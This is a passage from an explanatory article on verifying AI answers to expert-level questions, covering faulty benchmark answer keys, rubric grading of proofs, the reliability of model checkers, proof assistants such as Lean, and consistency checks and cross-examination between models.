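The agreement also doesn't show how well Grok and Gemini would have done without the key, and another of Akimitsu's results suggests that checking without one would have been difficult. Half of the problem versions included an irrelevant passage, which lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers to these versions, the models were right 49.1% of the time, yet in 84.6% of responses the final answer followed from the reasoning shown. So at least about seven in ten of the wrong answers followed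 from the reasoning shown, and a checker that only looked for contradictions would have passed most of them.

### When the key is wrong

Han and colleagues found that six of their 755 answer keys relied on doubtful records, and several of those records probably came from cells tested under indoor light. Excluding those six questions changed kappa by at most 0.005. Keys written by people for very hard questions are much less reliable, and Humanity's Last Exam is the best-studied example.

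The exam has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About two-fifths of the questions are mathematics. Each question is multiple choice or has a short answer, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the models' answers with the key. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published the final version in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). GPT-5 had the best score in the paper, 25.3%.

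A question could enter the exam only if several leading models had failed it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and reviewers with graduate degrees chose among them. The filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models can solve 80% of the others, the filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 bad ones. This raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%, and only the human reviewers can lower it.

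In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, used a literature-searching model and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answer keys and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response. A conflict with published papers does not prove a key wrong, particularly as contributors could draw on unpublished research, but 30% is too many to explain this way.

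The physics questions were no better. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists reviewed those 98 and blamed the question or its answer key for 86, the grader for 4 and the model for only 8.

Some of the faults are simple. The answer to one question is the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. The key gave −√2 because of a slip in the last line of arithmetic, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. No cosine is greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. Other questions left out necessary information. One in CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems, was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it didn't specify which of two common conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

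After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of the exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This rise depends entirely on the reviewers being right about those questions. The original score means about 95 of 202 answers were marked correct, and 95 of the remaining 116 would be 82%, so the removal alone accounts for the gain. The reviewers were doctoral students who could see the model's response and a preliminary AI review, which may have swayed some of them. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, usually about whether the question or the model was at fault, and a third review settled those cases. Even if a third of the 86 labels were mistaken, faulty questions would account for most of the rejections.

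CritPt provides better evidence because specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. The official answer keys are secret, so the specialists worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32.3% on the full set under the official grading. Against the specialists' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56 problems as originally written and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after repairs. Anthropic separately corrected 31 of the problem statements, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

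Something similar happened with TheoPhysEval. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but at first it appeared to have failed several of those 49. When Chandra and colleagues took these cases back to the physicists who had written the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

The physicists knew that Astra disagreed with them, which could have influenced their corrections. But the answers were numbers that were hard to guess, so a corrected calculation would be unlikely to match Astra's figure by chance. For the same reason, a first-time match is good evidence that both the key and the model are right, unless they share a mistake, which is possible because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems. A match on a two-option answer, such as "cis" or "trans",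 would be far weaker evidence.

Wrong keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 keys are wrong. If a model answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly, the checker will reject about 43 of its answers, and 3 of those will be right. If a model answers 95 correctly, the checker will reject about 10, and nearly 5 of those will be right.

### Reviewing a disputed key

The following procedure draws on the two physics studies, with some additions to guard against their weak points.

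1. Collect every question on which a strong model repeatedly contradicts the key, and start with those where models from different developers give the same answer. Add a random sample of accepted answers, because a wrong key can also let wrong answers through.
2. Rule out a grading error. Convert the units, put the same numbers into both expressions, and see whether the results differ.
3. Give the question to a specialist in its subfield, who should outline a solution before seeing the key, the model's answer or any AI-written review. The CritPt reviewers had similar instructions.
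4. Ask whether the question has only one answer. If the answer depends on an unstated assumption, the fault lies with the question, even if the key is right under one reading.
5. Compare the derivations and find the first step at which they part. For the octatriene question, this would be whether heat makes the two ends of the chain turn in opposite directions or in the same one. Recompute that step or look it up.
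6. Have a second specialist judge the case independently, and a third if the first two disagree.
7. Correct the key, add the missing assumption or drop the question. Then regrade every model's answer to it, including the answers that passed under the old key.

Accepting more than one convention sometimes works as a simpler fix for missing assumptions. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues noticed that two of their problems left a convention unspecified, so they accepted every convention that appeared in the answers. But a later model might use a different one, and the grader would then wrongly reject its answer.

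Non-experts can do the first two steps themselves, and they can occasionally spot a faulty answer key without a specialist. For example, noticing that the ratio in the star question cannot be negative requires only school trigonometry.

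## Marking long answers and proofs

On the octatriene question, a model could reach "cis" through two mistakes that cancel out. It could choose the rule for light-driven reactions, under which both ends of the chain turn the same way, and then misjudge where that turn leaves the methyl groups. A checker that compared the reply with the key would pass it, but a checker with a rubric could also mark the reasoning. Explanations, derivations and proofs also need a rubric.

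### What goes into a rubric

A rubric for a proof usually splits the solution into steps and gives each one points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems with such rubrics. One problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, describes a polynomial and asks for a proof that at least one of its roots is not a real number. Of the seven points, one is for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for showing that a pair of related polynomials must lack the same power of x, two for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers, and two for proving that no such polynomial can have only distinct real roots.

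The rubric also caps the total score at 3 points for a solution that stops after the second step and at 5 for one with a flawed proof of the last step. Working through examples or quoting theorems earns no points.

Limits like these matter most for fatal errors, which would lower the score too little if graders only added up points. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) presents 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or another driver compresses a capsule of fuel until it fuses. For a numerical question, 55% of the marks are for the value, 15% for units, 20% for the method and 10% for assumptions and uncertainty. An answer with the right value and an invalid method could otherwise earn 80% from the other three parts, so the rubric caps it at 70%. A critical physics error caps the score at 40%, even if the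 final number is right.

Some rubrics describe levels of quality instead of steps. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used six levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The most important boundary is between 0.9, for a proof that leaves a small point unexplained, and 0.75, for a proof that contains an error, even an isolated one.

One of their problems, with numbers in place of letters, concerns a network of 100 points in which any 50 points have at least 60 neighbours between them. Someone names a series of sets, each leaving out at most 10 points. The task is to prove that there is a route along the links whose first point is in the first set, second point in the second set, and so on.

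The solution tracks every point such a route could have reached. At the start there are at least 90. Any 50 of those have at least 60 neighbours, of which at most 10 lie outside the second set, so the route could have reached at least 50 points in the second set. The same argument works for every later set. Tracing back from any point in the last set gives the route.

A proof that leaves out the tracing-back step scores 0.9, because that step follows immediately from the rest. A proof scores 0.75 if it applies the condition on 50 points directly to a larger set, apparently because the author didn't realise that the condition covers only sets of 50. A proof that extends the route one point at a time, without showing that it can't get stuck, scores 0.5. A proof that argues only that the sets are large scores 0.25.

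Writing detailed rubrics for hundreds of problems is slow, so both teams had a language model write the first drafts. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem with its reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the resulting rubrics to be reasonable and high-quality. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts revise every draft until it matched how they would grade.

### A right answer from an invalid proof

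*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. One of the easier problems asks for every function g on the real numbers that is strictly increasing, takes every real value, and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for all x.

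OpenAI's o3 began by trying a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. The left side of the equation becomes a²x + ab + b, and the right side becomes (a + 20)x + b. The two match for every x only if a² = a + 20 and ab = 0. The first equation gives a = 5 or a = −4, and the second then gives b = 0. An increasing function needs a positive slope, so a must be 5, and o3 gave g(x) = 5x as the unique solution.

The answer and every line of the algebra are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation rules out every other straight line but doesn't consider curves. Luong and colleagues note that such a solution would earn little or nothing in a competition.

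A complete proof has to cover all functions. One way is to start from any number x and apply g repeatedly, forwards and backwards. This gives a sequence in which each term is the previous term plus 20 times the one before that, and every such sequence has the form A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ. The equation also forces g(0) = 0, so, since g is increasing, every term has the same sign as x. Going backwards, the second part shrinks more slowly than the first and keeps changing sign, so B must be 0 and g(x) = 5x.

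Going backwards is possible only because g takes every real value, and o3 never used that condition. An unused condition is often a sign of a gap, and anyone can check for unused conditions before following the argument in detail.

Final answers are a rough guide to the quality of research-level proofs too. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 problems from working mathematicians, who also graded the models' proofs from 0 to 3. Many problems came with short-answer follow-up questions, and scores on those questions correlated with the proof grades at only 0.51.

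Schmitt and colleagues also report that a model typically makes just one mistake, such as a simplifying assumption or a false claim presented as a well-known result, that makes the problem much easier. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so their agreement can mislead a reader. A checker that skims for general competence will miss this kind of error because the rest of the answer is competent.

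### Marking open-ended science answers

Early attempts to have models mark specialist answers went badly. Szymanski and colleagues found that the models' scores correlated poorly with experts' scores. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites that finding and reports much better results.

Their most relevant test used 48 answers to questions about laboratory biology. Each question had its own rubric, a list of 1 to 22 points that a good answer should contain, and three biologists with doctorates had already marked every answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the whole rubric in one prompt. Its scores differed from the experts' average by 12.0% of the scale, or 1.2 points on a ten-point question. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology differed by 18.7% using the same rubric.

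The non-experts did better than the results from GPQA might suggest, probably because looking for listed points in an answer takes far less knowledge than judging it unaided. The model's lead over them is uncertain, because it shrank to 1.5 percentage points when Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, and a gap that small could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 was, however, more than a thousand times cheaper and faster than the research assistants. The answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a leading model's.

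More elaborate methods seldom helped. Asking about each point in a separate prompt reduced the error of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%, but did not help GPT-4.1. Having a model rewrite the rubric did not improve marking on these questions. Automatically tuning the prompt on artificial examples raised GPT-4o's error from 13.1% to 28.3%. Dev and colleagues recommend a single prompt with the experts' own rubric, although they tested no reasoning models.

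The fusion study used newer checkers and harder questions. Radha and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra mark the answers of 22 models, without telling the checkers which model wrote each answer. The final score was the median of the three checkers' scores, and a critical error counted only if two checkers reported it.

One of the questions shows why this matters. A light fluid is pushing against a heavier one, which makes the boundary between them unstable, so that any ripple in it grows. The ripple starts with a height of 1 micrometre and a wavelength of 100, and the question asks for its height after 1 nanosecond and after 3.3. The textbook formula for small ripples is

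height = starting height × cosh(γt)

where γ is about 1.6 per nanosecond here. It gives 2.6 micrometres at the first time and about 100 at the second. But the formula holds only while the ripple is much smaller than its wavelength, and by 3.3 nanoseconds the predicted height equals the wavelength. In one of the two models that the physicists accept, the rapid growth ends after about 1.9 nanoseconds, when the height reaches a tenth of the wavelength, and the ripple then grows at a steady speed. This gives a height of about 33 micrometres at 3.3 nanoseconds, a third of what the formula predicts.

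None of the four best models calculated the later height correctly, though two of them warned that the formula no longer held. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave one attempt at this question 100 marks, but the other two checkers found a critical physics error and each gave it 40. Anyone relying on Mistral alone would have thought the answer was perfect. The median of the three marks is 40, while the average would have been 60.

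Checkers disagreed like this fairly often. Depending on the pair, two checkers agreed on the rubric points 60% to 76% of the time, and they agreed 82% to 88% of the time on whether an answer contained a critical error. Disagreements about critical errors have large effects because an answer with one is capped at 40%. The checkers reported critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on which model wrote them. A model with such errors in 58% of its answers can average at most 65 marks (0.58 × 40 + 0.42 × 100).

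Radha and colleagues reviewed 30 of the verdicts, three for each of ten questions, and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but a checker that was wrong 5% of the time would still get 30 independent verdicts right about one time in five, and verdicts on the same answer are not independent. Two of the checkers were also among the 22 models under test, which is a problem with how the checkers were chosen.

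### How often checkers pass faulty proofs

QEDBench is a much larger test of the checkers. Its 272 problems come from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten areas of mathematics and computer science. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts marked each proof and a third settled disagreements. Seven checkers then scored the same proofs with the same rubrics. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, and 67.7% passed by the experts' marks.

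| Checker | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 83% |

(The precision figures and the rounded false rejection rates follow from the other numbers.)

Accepting every proof unread would have given a precision of 67.7%, so a pass from Llama 4 Maverick added little evidence that a proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because the correct proofs it failed partly offset the faulty ones it passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven models, passed more than a third of the faulty proofs, and about one in six of the proofs it passed was faulty.

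Some of these false acceptances were off by only one level, as when an expert gave a proof 0.75 and a checker gave it 0.9. On average, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13. Still, a score of 0.75 means that the proof contains an error, and someone who wants to build on the result needs to know that.

The leniency varied by subject. The most that each checker raised the average score in any subject was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen and Llama, that subject was combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that checkers give such proofs credit for looking rigorous. The pattern may also partly reflect the number of faulty proofs in each subject. A checker that passes a fixed share of faulty proofs will inflate scores most where faulty proofs are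 most common, and the models wrote many more of them in combinatorics than elsewhere (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote passing proofs for 27.3% of problems there, compared with 100% in differential equations).

In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were instead too harsh, scoring proofs 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts. This is probably because specialists let authors skip routine steps, while these models deducted marks for the omissions. A single correction for leniency, such as subtracting 0.1 from every score, would therefore make the scores less accurate in some subjects.

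Gonzalez and colleagues had each checker give a score before explaining it, which may have made the checkers look worse. A model that doesn't reason before replying has to score the answer without working through it first, so this order would hurt Llama 4 Maverick more than a reasoning model such as GPT-5.2 Pro. Asking for a pass or fail instead of a score did not reduce the leniency. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and current checkers may well make fewer of these errors.

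### How much the rubric helps

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the rubric directly. Experts had marked 435 proofs, three for each ProofBench problem, on a scale from 0 to 7. Several checkers then marked the same proofs using the rubric, a reference solution, both or neither. The results below are for o3, the best of these checkers.

| What o3 saw besides the proof | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Within one point of the experts |
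|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Rubric | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

The rubric helped more than the reference solution, and it helped the weaker checkers even more. DeepSeek-R1's average error fell from 2.84 points to 1.30. Most of the improvement was in marking bad proofs. With neither aid, o3 overmarked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points, apparently because it could not judge how close a partial argument was to a solution.

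Some of this gain came without the checker finding more errors. The experts had used the same rubrics, so a checker that saw them also learned how many points the experts would give for each step. When Ma and colleagues replaced the rubrics with model-written ones for the same problems, o3's marks matched the experts' less closely.

In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second, stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. Its marks barely changed, and their correlation with the experts' marks went from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that better instructions would improve checkers little and that further progress will have to come from training. But both of their rubrics already set out the steps of a correct proof for the problem, while Ma and colleagues compared having such a rubric with having none, so the two results don't conflict. Together with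 the RAND results, this suggests that a rubric written for the particular question helps a great deal, but refining its wording helps very little.

A rubric can also make marking less accurate when a solution takes a route that the rubric's writers did not foresee. Human graders in both projects had instructions to give full credit for any valid proof. Ma and colleagues tried the same with the checkers, telling them to match the steps of an alternative proof to rubric steps of equal weight. This helped o3, whose average error was 0.96 points with the flexible instruction and 1.10 when it had to follow the rubric strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict version, presumably because they gave too much credit under the flexible one.

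Luong and colleagues describe a case where a checker misgraded a proof. A model had solved a geometry problem by a method unlike anything in the reference solution or the rubric. Its main lemma was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a certain segment keeps a fixed slope, but adding that condition made the proof easy to complete. A human expert gave the solution 6 points out of 7, while the checker marked the whole solution wrong.

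The reverse mistake also happens. When Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions that their checker had tended to misjudge, they found that it sometimes rewarded proofs for matching the rubric's structure even though the proofs' central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in the explanation. In other cases it deducted points twice for one flaw or demanded reasons for trivial steps. Anyone reviewing a checker's marks could start by looking for these faults, and should be especially careful with a proof that follows the rubric's outline closely but is vague at the hardest step.

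### Why a high correlation can hide wrong verdicts

Luong and colleagues report results that look far better than those from QEDBench. Their checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and a rubric, and gives the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. They used it to mark proofs by 14 models, then compared each model's average score with its average score from experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

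These figures measure how well the checker ranks models, which is much easier than marking a single proof because errors partly cancel when marks are averaged. Suppose a checker typically misses the right mark by 2 points out of 7, too high as often as too low. Its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by 2/√30, or about 0.4 points, which is 5% of the scale. The experts' scores for models on the harder problems ranged from about 3% to 66%, so errors of this size hardly affect the ranking, even though the mark for any one proof is still typically off by 2 points.

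Correlation is also unaffected by leniency that applies equally to every model. If a checker added one point to each proof's score, the correlation would not change, but more faulty proofs would pass. Luong and colleagues say that their checker tends to score too high.

The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. Twelve of the 14 models scored below 25% on the harder problems, so the two strong ones account for much of the correlation. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 internal systems from Google DeepMind's own work on the olympiad. Those systems were probably more alike, which would make them harder to rank.

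Results were very different in a separate test of single verdicts, which used 1,000 solutions divided about equally among four categories from "correct" to "incorrect". Guessing would score about 25%. The best checker, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. Averaging explains at most part of the difference, because the checkers in this test also had no rubric or reference solution. In the ProofBench results, adding both raised the share of o3's marks within one point of the experts' marks from about half to about three quarters.

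One of the errors the checker tended to miss is easy to see once pointed out. A solution showed that a quantity A was at least as large as B and at least as large as C, then concluded that B was at least as large as C. If A = 5, B = 1 and C = 3, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the actual proof, A, B and C were long expressions with fourth roots, and the step looked like routine algebra. A mistake like this invalidates the proof, even though it changes the model's average score very little.

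### How far experts agree with each other

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any checker can match them. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert mark 41% of the ProofBench solutions, and the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Their best checker, which took the median of five runs of o3, came within one point of the experts 77.7% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the experts did with each other. Both figures are for problems with a fixed scale and a shared rubric.

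Agreement is harder to reach on research mathematics. When Schmitt and colleagues had other mathematicians regrade a small sample of IMProofBench answers, the two grades were identical in 56.2% of cases and within one point in 89.6%. The second figure is similar to ProofBench's, but it is much weaker evidence of agreement because IMProofBench has only four grades. Two people who picked grades at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 34% on a scale from 0 to 7. A one-point difference on the shorter scale can also separate a complete solution from an incomplete one.

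Some of this gap probably comes from the rubrics. The ProofBench graders had a detailed rubric for each problem and practised together before they started, while the IMProofBench graders judged overall progress. Whatever the cause, a disputed mark on a research-level proof needs to be checked by a second expert, just as a disputed answer key does.

### What a proof assistant settles

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can avoid most of these disagreements. An author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The program gives no partial credit, and confident wording does not affect the result. It would reject o3's argument about g because no rule leads from "no other straight line works" to "no other function works", and it would reject the faulty inequality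 for the same kind of reason.

The drawback is having to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation brittle and extremely hard, which was one of their reasons for studying checkers that read ordinary proofs. Models have since become much better at writing formal proofs.

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what its author meant. In the network problem, it might not. Mathematicians usually use "path" for a route that never visits the same point twice. But the series of sets can be longer than the number of points in the network, and then any route has to repeat some points. A formal version that required a path in the strict sense would therefore be false. The number of points may also be odd. Half of 101 is 50.5, and no set has 50.5 members, so if the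 formal version used exact division, the condition on neighbours would apply to no set in a network of 101 points. Even a network without links would then satisfy the condition, and the theorem would again be false.

Mistakes that make the formal statement false come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make the statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a slip in the formal version requires any 50 of the 100 points to have at least 110 neighbours instead of 60. No network of 100 points can meet that condition, so any claim about all the networks that meet it is true. Lean would then accept a very short proof that is correct but has no bearing on the original problem.

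A reviewer can guard against this by finding an example that satisfies all the conditions. If every point in the network is linked to every other, any 50 points have all 100 as neighbours, so the correct version passes this test and the version with 110 fails. The reviewer should also read every definition the statement relies on, since an error in a definition changes the theorem without changing its wording. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add an assumption as an axiom, but it can also list everything a proof assumes, so these gaps are easy to find.

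Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement, but this takes them far less time than reading the proof. The network theorem can be stated in a few lines, as can many results whose proofs run to hundreds of pages.

Proof assistants are less useful for most of the science questions. Lean could verify that the formula for the growing ripple follows from the equations for small ripples, but not whether those equations still describe a ripple as tall as its wavelength, which is where the best models' answers failed.

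## Questioning an answer when there is no key

Many expert questions come without an answer key, a rubric or a formal proof. A checker can still question the checked model further and compare its replies. If heating the same octatriene gives the trans ring in one reply and the cis ring in another, at least one reply is wrong, and a checker can recognize this without knowing any chemistry.

### Asking again, asking differently, asking the opposite

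The simplest test is to ask the same question several times in separate sessions. The method called self-consistency takes the most common answer as final and uses the share of samples that agree with it as a measure of confidence. On a question with two options, eight random guesses would all agree less than 1% of the time, so eight replies of "trans" show that the model isn't guessing. But "trans" could still be wrong, because a model that consistently misapplies the rule for light-driven reactions will also give the same answer every time.

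*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. As models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on repeated errors. Resampling therefore exposes a smaller share of the errors as models get stronger. Repeated errors often differed between models, which is one reason to use a different model as the checker.

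A checker can also change the question in a way that has a known effect on the answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They find questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then test whether the model's answers are related in that way too. For example, two wordings of one question must get the same answer, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Without knowing who will win the World Cup, anyone can check that a team given a 50% chance of winning is also given at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

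They tested four such rules on forecasts by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.2 as strong. A model that gave an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 55% chance would score 0.25.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
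| Sports records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between samples explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%. Strong violations of the other two rules they retested did not fall (17.3% for rewording and 68.6% for Bayes' rule). A model can thus be made to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general, so a pass means less if the model's developers trained or prompted it for that check.

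Far stronger systems fail such tests too. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human, yet rotating or mirroring a position, in cases where this makes no difference to the game, could change its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. At least one of the estimates must be badly wrong, although we can't tell which from the test. Passing proves much less than failing because, as Fluri and colleagues point out, a system may still have bugs that the test didn't find.

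Open questions tend to reveal more than yes-or-no ones. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models list papers and books on 200 computer science topics, then tried to identify the invented titles by questioning the same models. A model can easily answer "yes" when asked whether an invented paper exists, but naming the same authors for it in three separate sessions is much harder. In one example, a model attributed the same survey article to three entirely different groups of people across three sessions. GPT-4 and the other models often contradicted themselves about invented references and often named the right authors for real ones.

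Agrawal and colleagues caution that agreement across sessions suggests a statement has some basis in the training data, but does not show that it is true. They give the example of the popular misconception that people use only 10% of their brains, which a model could repeat in any number of sessions.

### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) combined these kinds of question into a conversation modelled on the cross-examination of a witness. The checker writes questions about a claim, and the checked model answers them one at a time. The checker can then ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it judges the claim correct or incorrect. In one case, the checked model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the checker asked it who the god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus, and the checker rejected the claim.

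The results were good for their time. In one test, ChatGPT was both examiner and examinee on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the final verdict was the majority of three examinations. ChatGPT had answered 77.2% of the questions correctly. Asking it "are you sure?" caught 17.9% of its wrong answers, while cross-examination caught 80.8%, and 84.5% of the answers that cross-examination rejected were wrong. Out of every 1,000 answers, cross-examination would therefore accept about 738 right ones and 44 wrong ones, so about 94% of the accepted answers would be right.

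Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations to see what kinds of questions the checkers asked. The examples below show the main kinds, applied to the octatriene answer.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Describe the ring that forms when this compound is heated. |
| Implication | Which ring forms under light instead of heat? (It must be the other one.) |
| Breaking the claim into steps | How many electrons take part? Which way do the two ends turn? Where does that leave the methyl groups? |
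| Request for evidence | Where is this rule published? |

Questions about implications seem to have been the most useful. They appeared in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT exposed an error, and in 70% of those in which the older GPT-3 did.

When the method failed, the checked model had usually given the checker more false information that was consistent with the original claim. In one case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked how many vertices it has, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each. That is a consistent description of a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. Asking for the number of edges wouldn't have exposed the error, because both solids have 12. It would have helped to check the replies against Euler's formula, by which vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for any convex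 polyhedron. An octahedron has eight faces, so the model's vertex count gives 8 − 12 + 8 = 4.

The same thing could happen with the octatriene. A model that has the rules for heat and light reversed will answer that heat gives the trans ring and light gives the cis ring. These answers are opposite, as they should be, and its account of how the ends turn will fit both. Its replies to all the questions in the table, except perhaps the last, will agree with one another.

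Writing good questions is also difficult. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with the reply that a consistent model would give. Human raters found that only 45% of the best version's attempts produced a question that could reveal a contradiction and had the correct expected reply. Another 30% produced no usable question. An open model prompted to write the questions directly did slightly worse, at 38%. These were small or middling models by current standards, but a poor question from any model does harm because the checked model can pass without facing a real test.

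### Prover-verifier deliberation, step by step

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a fixed procedure for this questioning, called prover-verifier deliberation. The model being checked is the prover, and the model checking it is the verifier.

1. The checked model chooses an answer and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims that can each be checked separately, and a short explanation.
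2. The checker accepts the argument, rejects it because of a clear error, or challenges the weakest sub-claim with a specific question.
3. After a challenge, the checked model defends that sub-claim in more detail. It may also change its answer.
4. The checker reads the reply and decides again. The dialogue ends when it accepts or rejects, or after its twelfth turn, when anything short of acceptance counts as a rejection.
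5. The answer counts as high-confidence only if the checker accepted it and the checked model never changed it. All other answers can go to a stronger model or a person.

A wrong answer about octatriene might rest on four sub-claims: six electrons take part, orbital symmetry decides the outcome, the two ends turn the same way, and this puts the methyl groups on opposite sides. The third is false. A checker that knows the symmetry rule can reject it at once, but one that doesn't can only ask for a justification, which will probably be as fluent as the original answer.

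Sedoc and colleagues print one complete dialogue, about designing a rapid test for a retrovirus. The checked model claimed that the virus's RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. The checker objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The checked model replied that direct sequencing exists but isn't the standard, validated method for diagnostic kits, and the checker accepted this. The final answer was right and counted as unchanged, but the claim about copying RNA was false as first stated, and the revised claim relied on regulatory norms that the checker couldn't look up. An answer can therefore survive a challenge because the model has weakened the supporting argument until no objection applies.

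### Why more rounds may not mean fewer errors

The procedure is modeled on interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. A good interactive proof has two properties. Completeness means that the verifier very probably accepts a true claim if the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier very probably rejects a false claim, whatever the prover replies.

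Checking a matrix product shows how repeated questions can expose a wrong answer without a key. Suppose an answer gives C as the product of two large matrices, A and B. The verifier can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which is far quicker than redoing the multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks with independently chosen lists.

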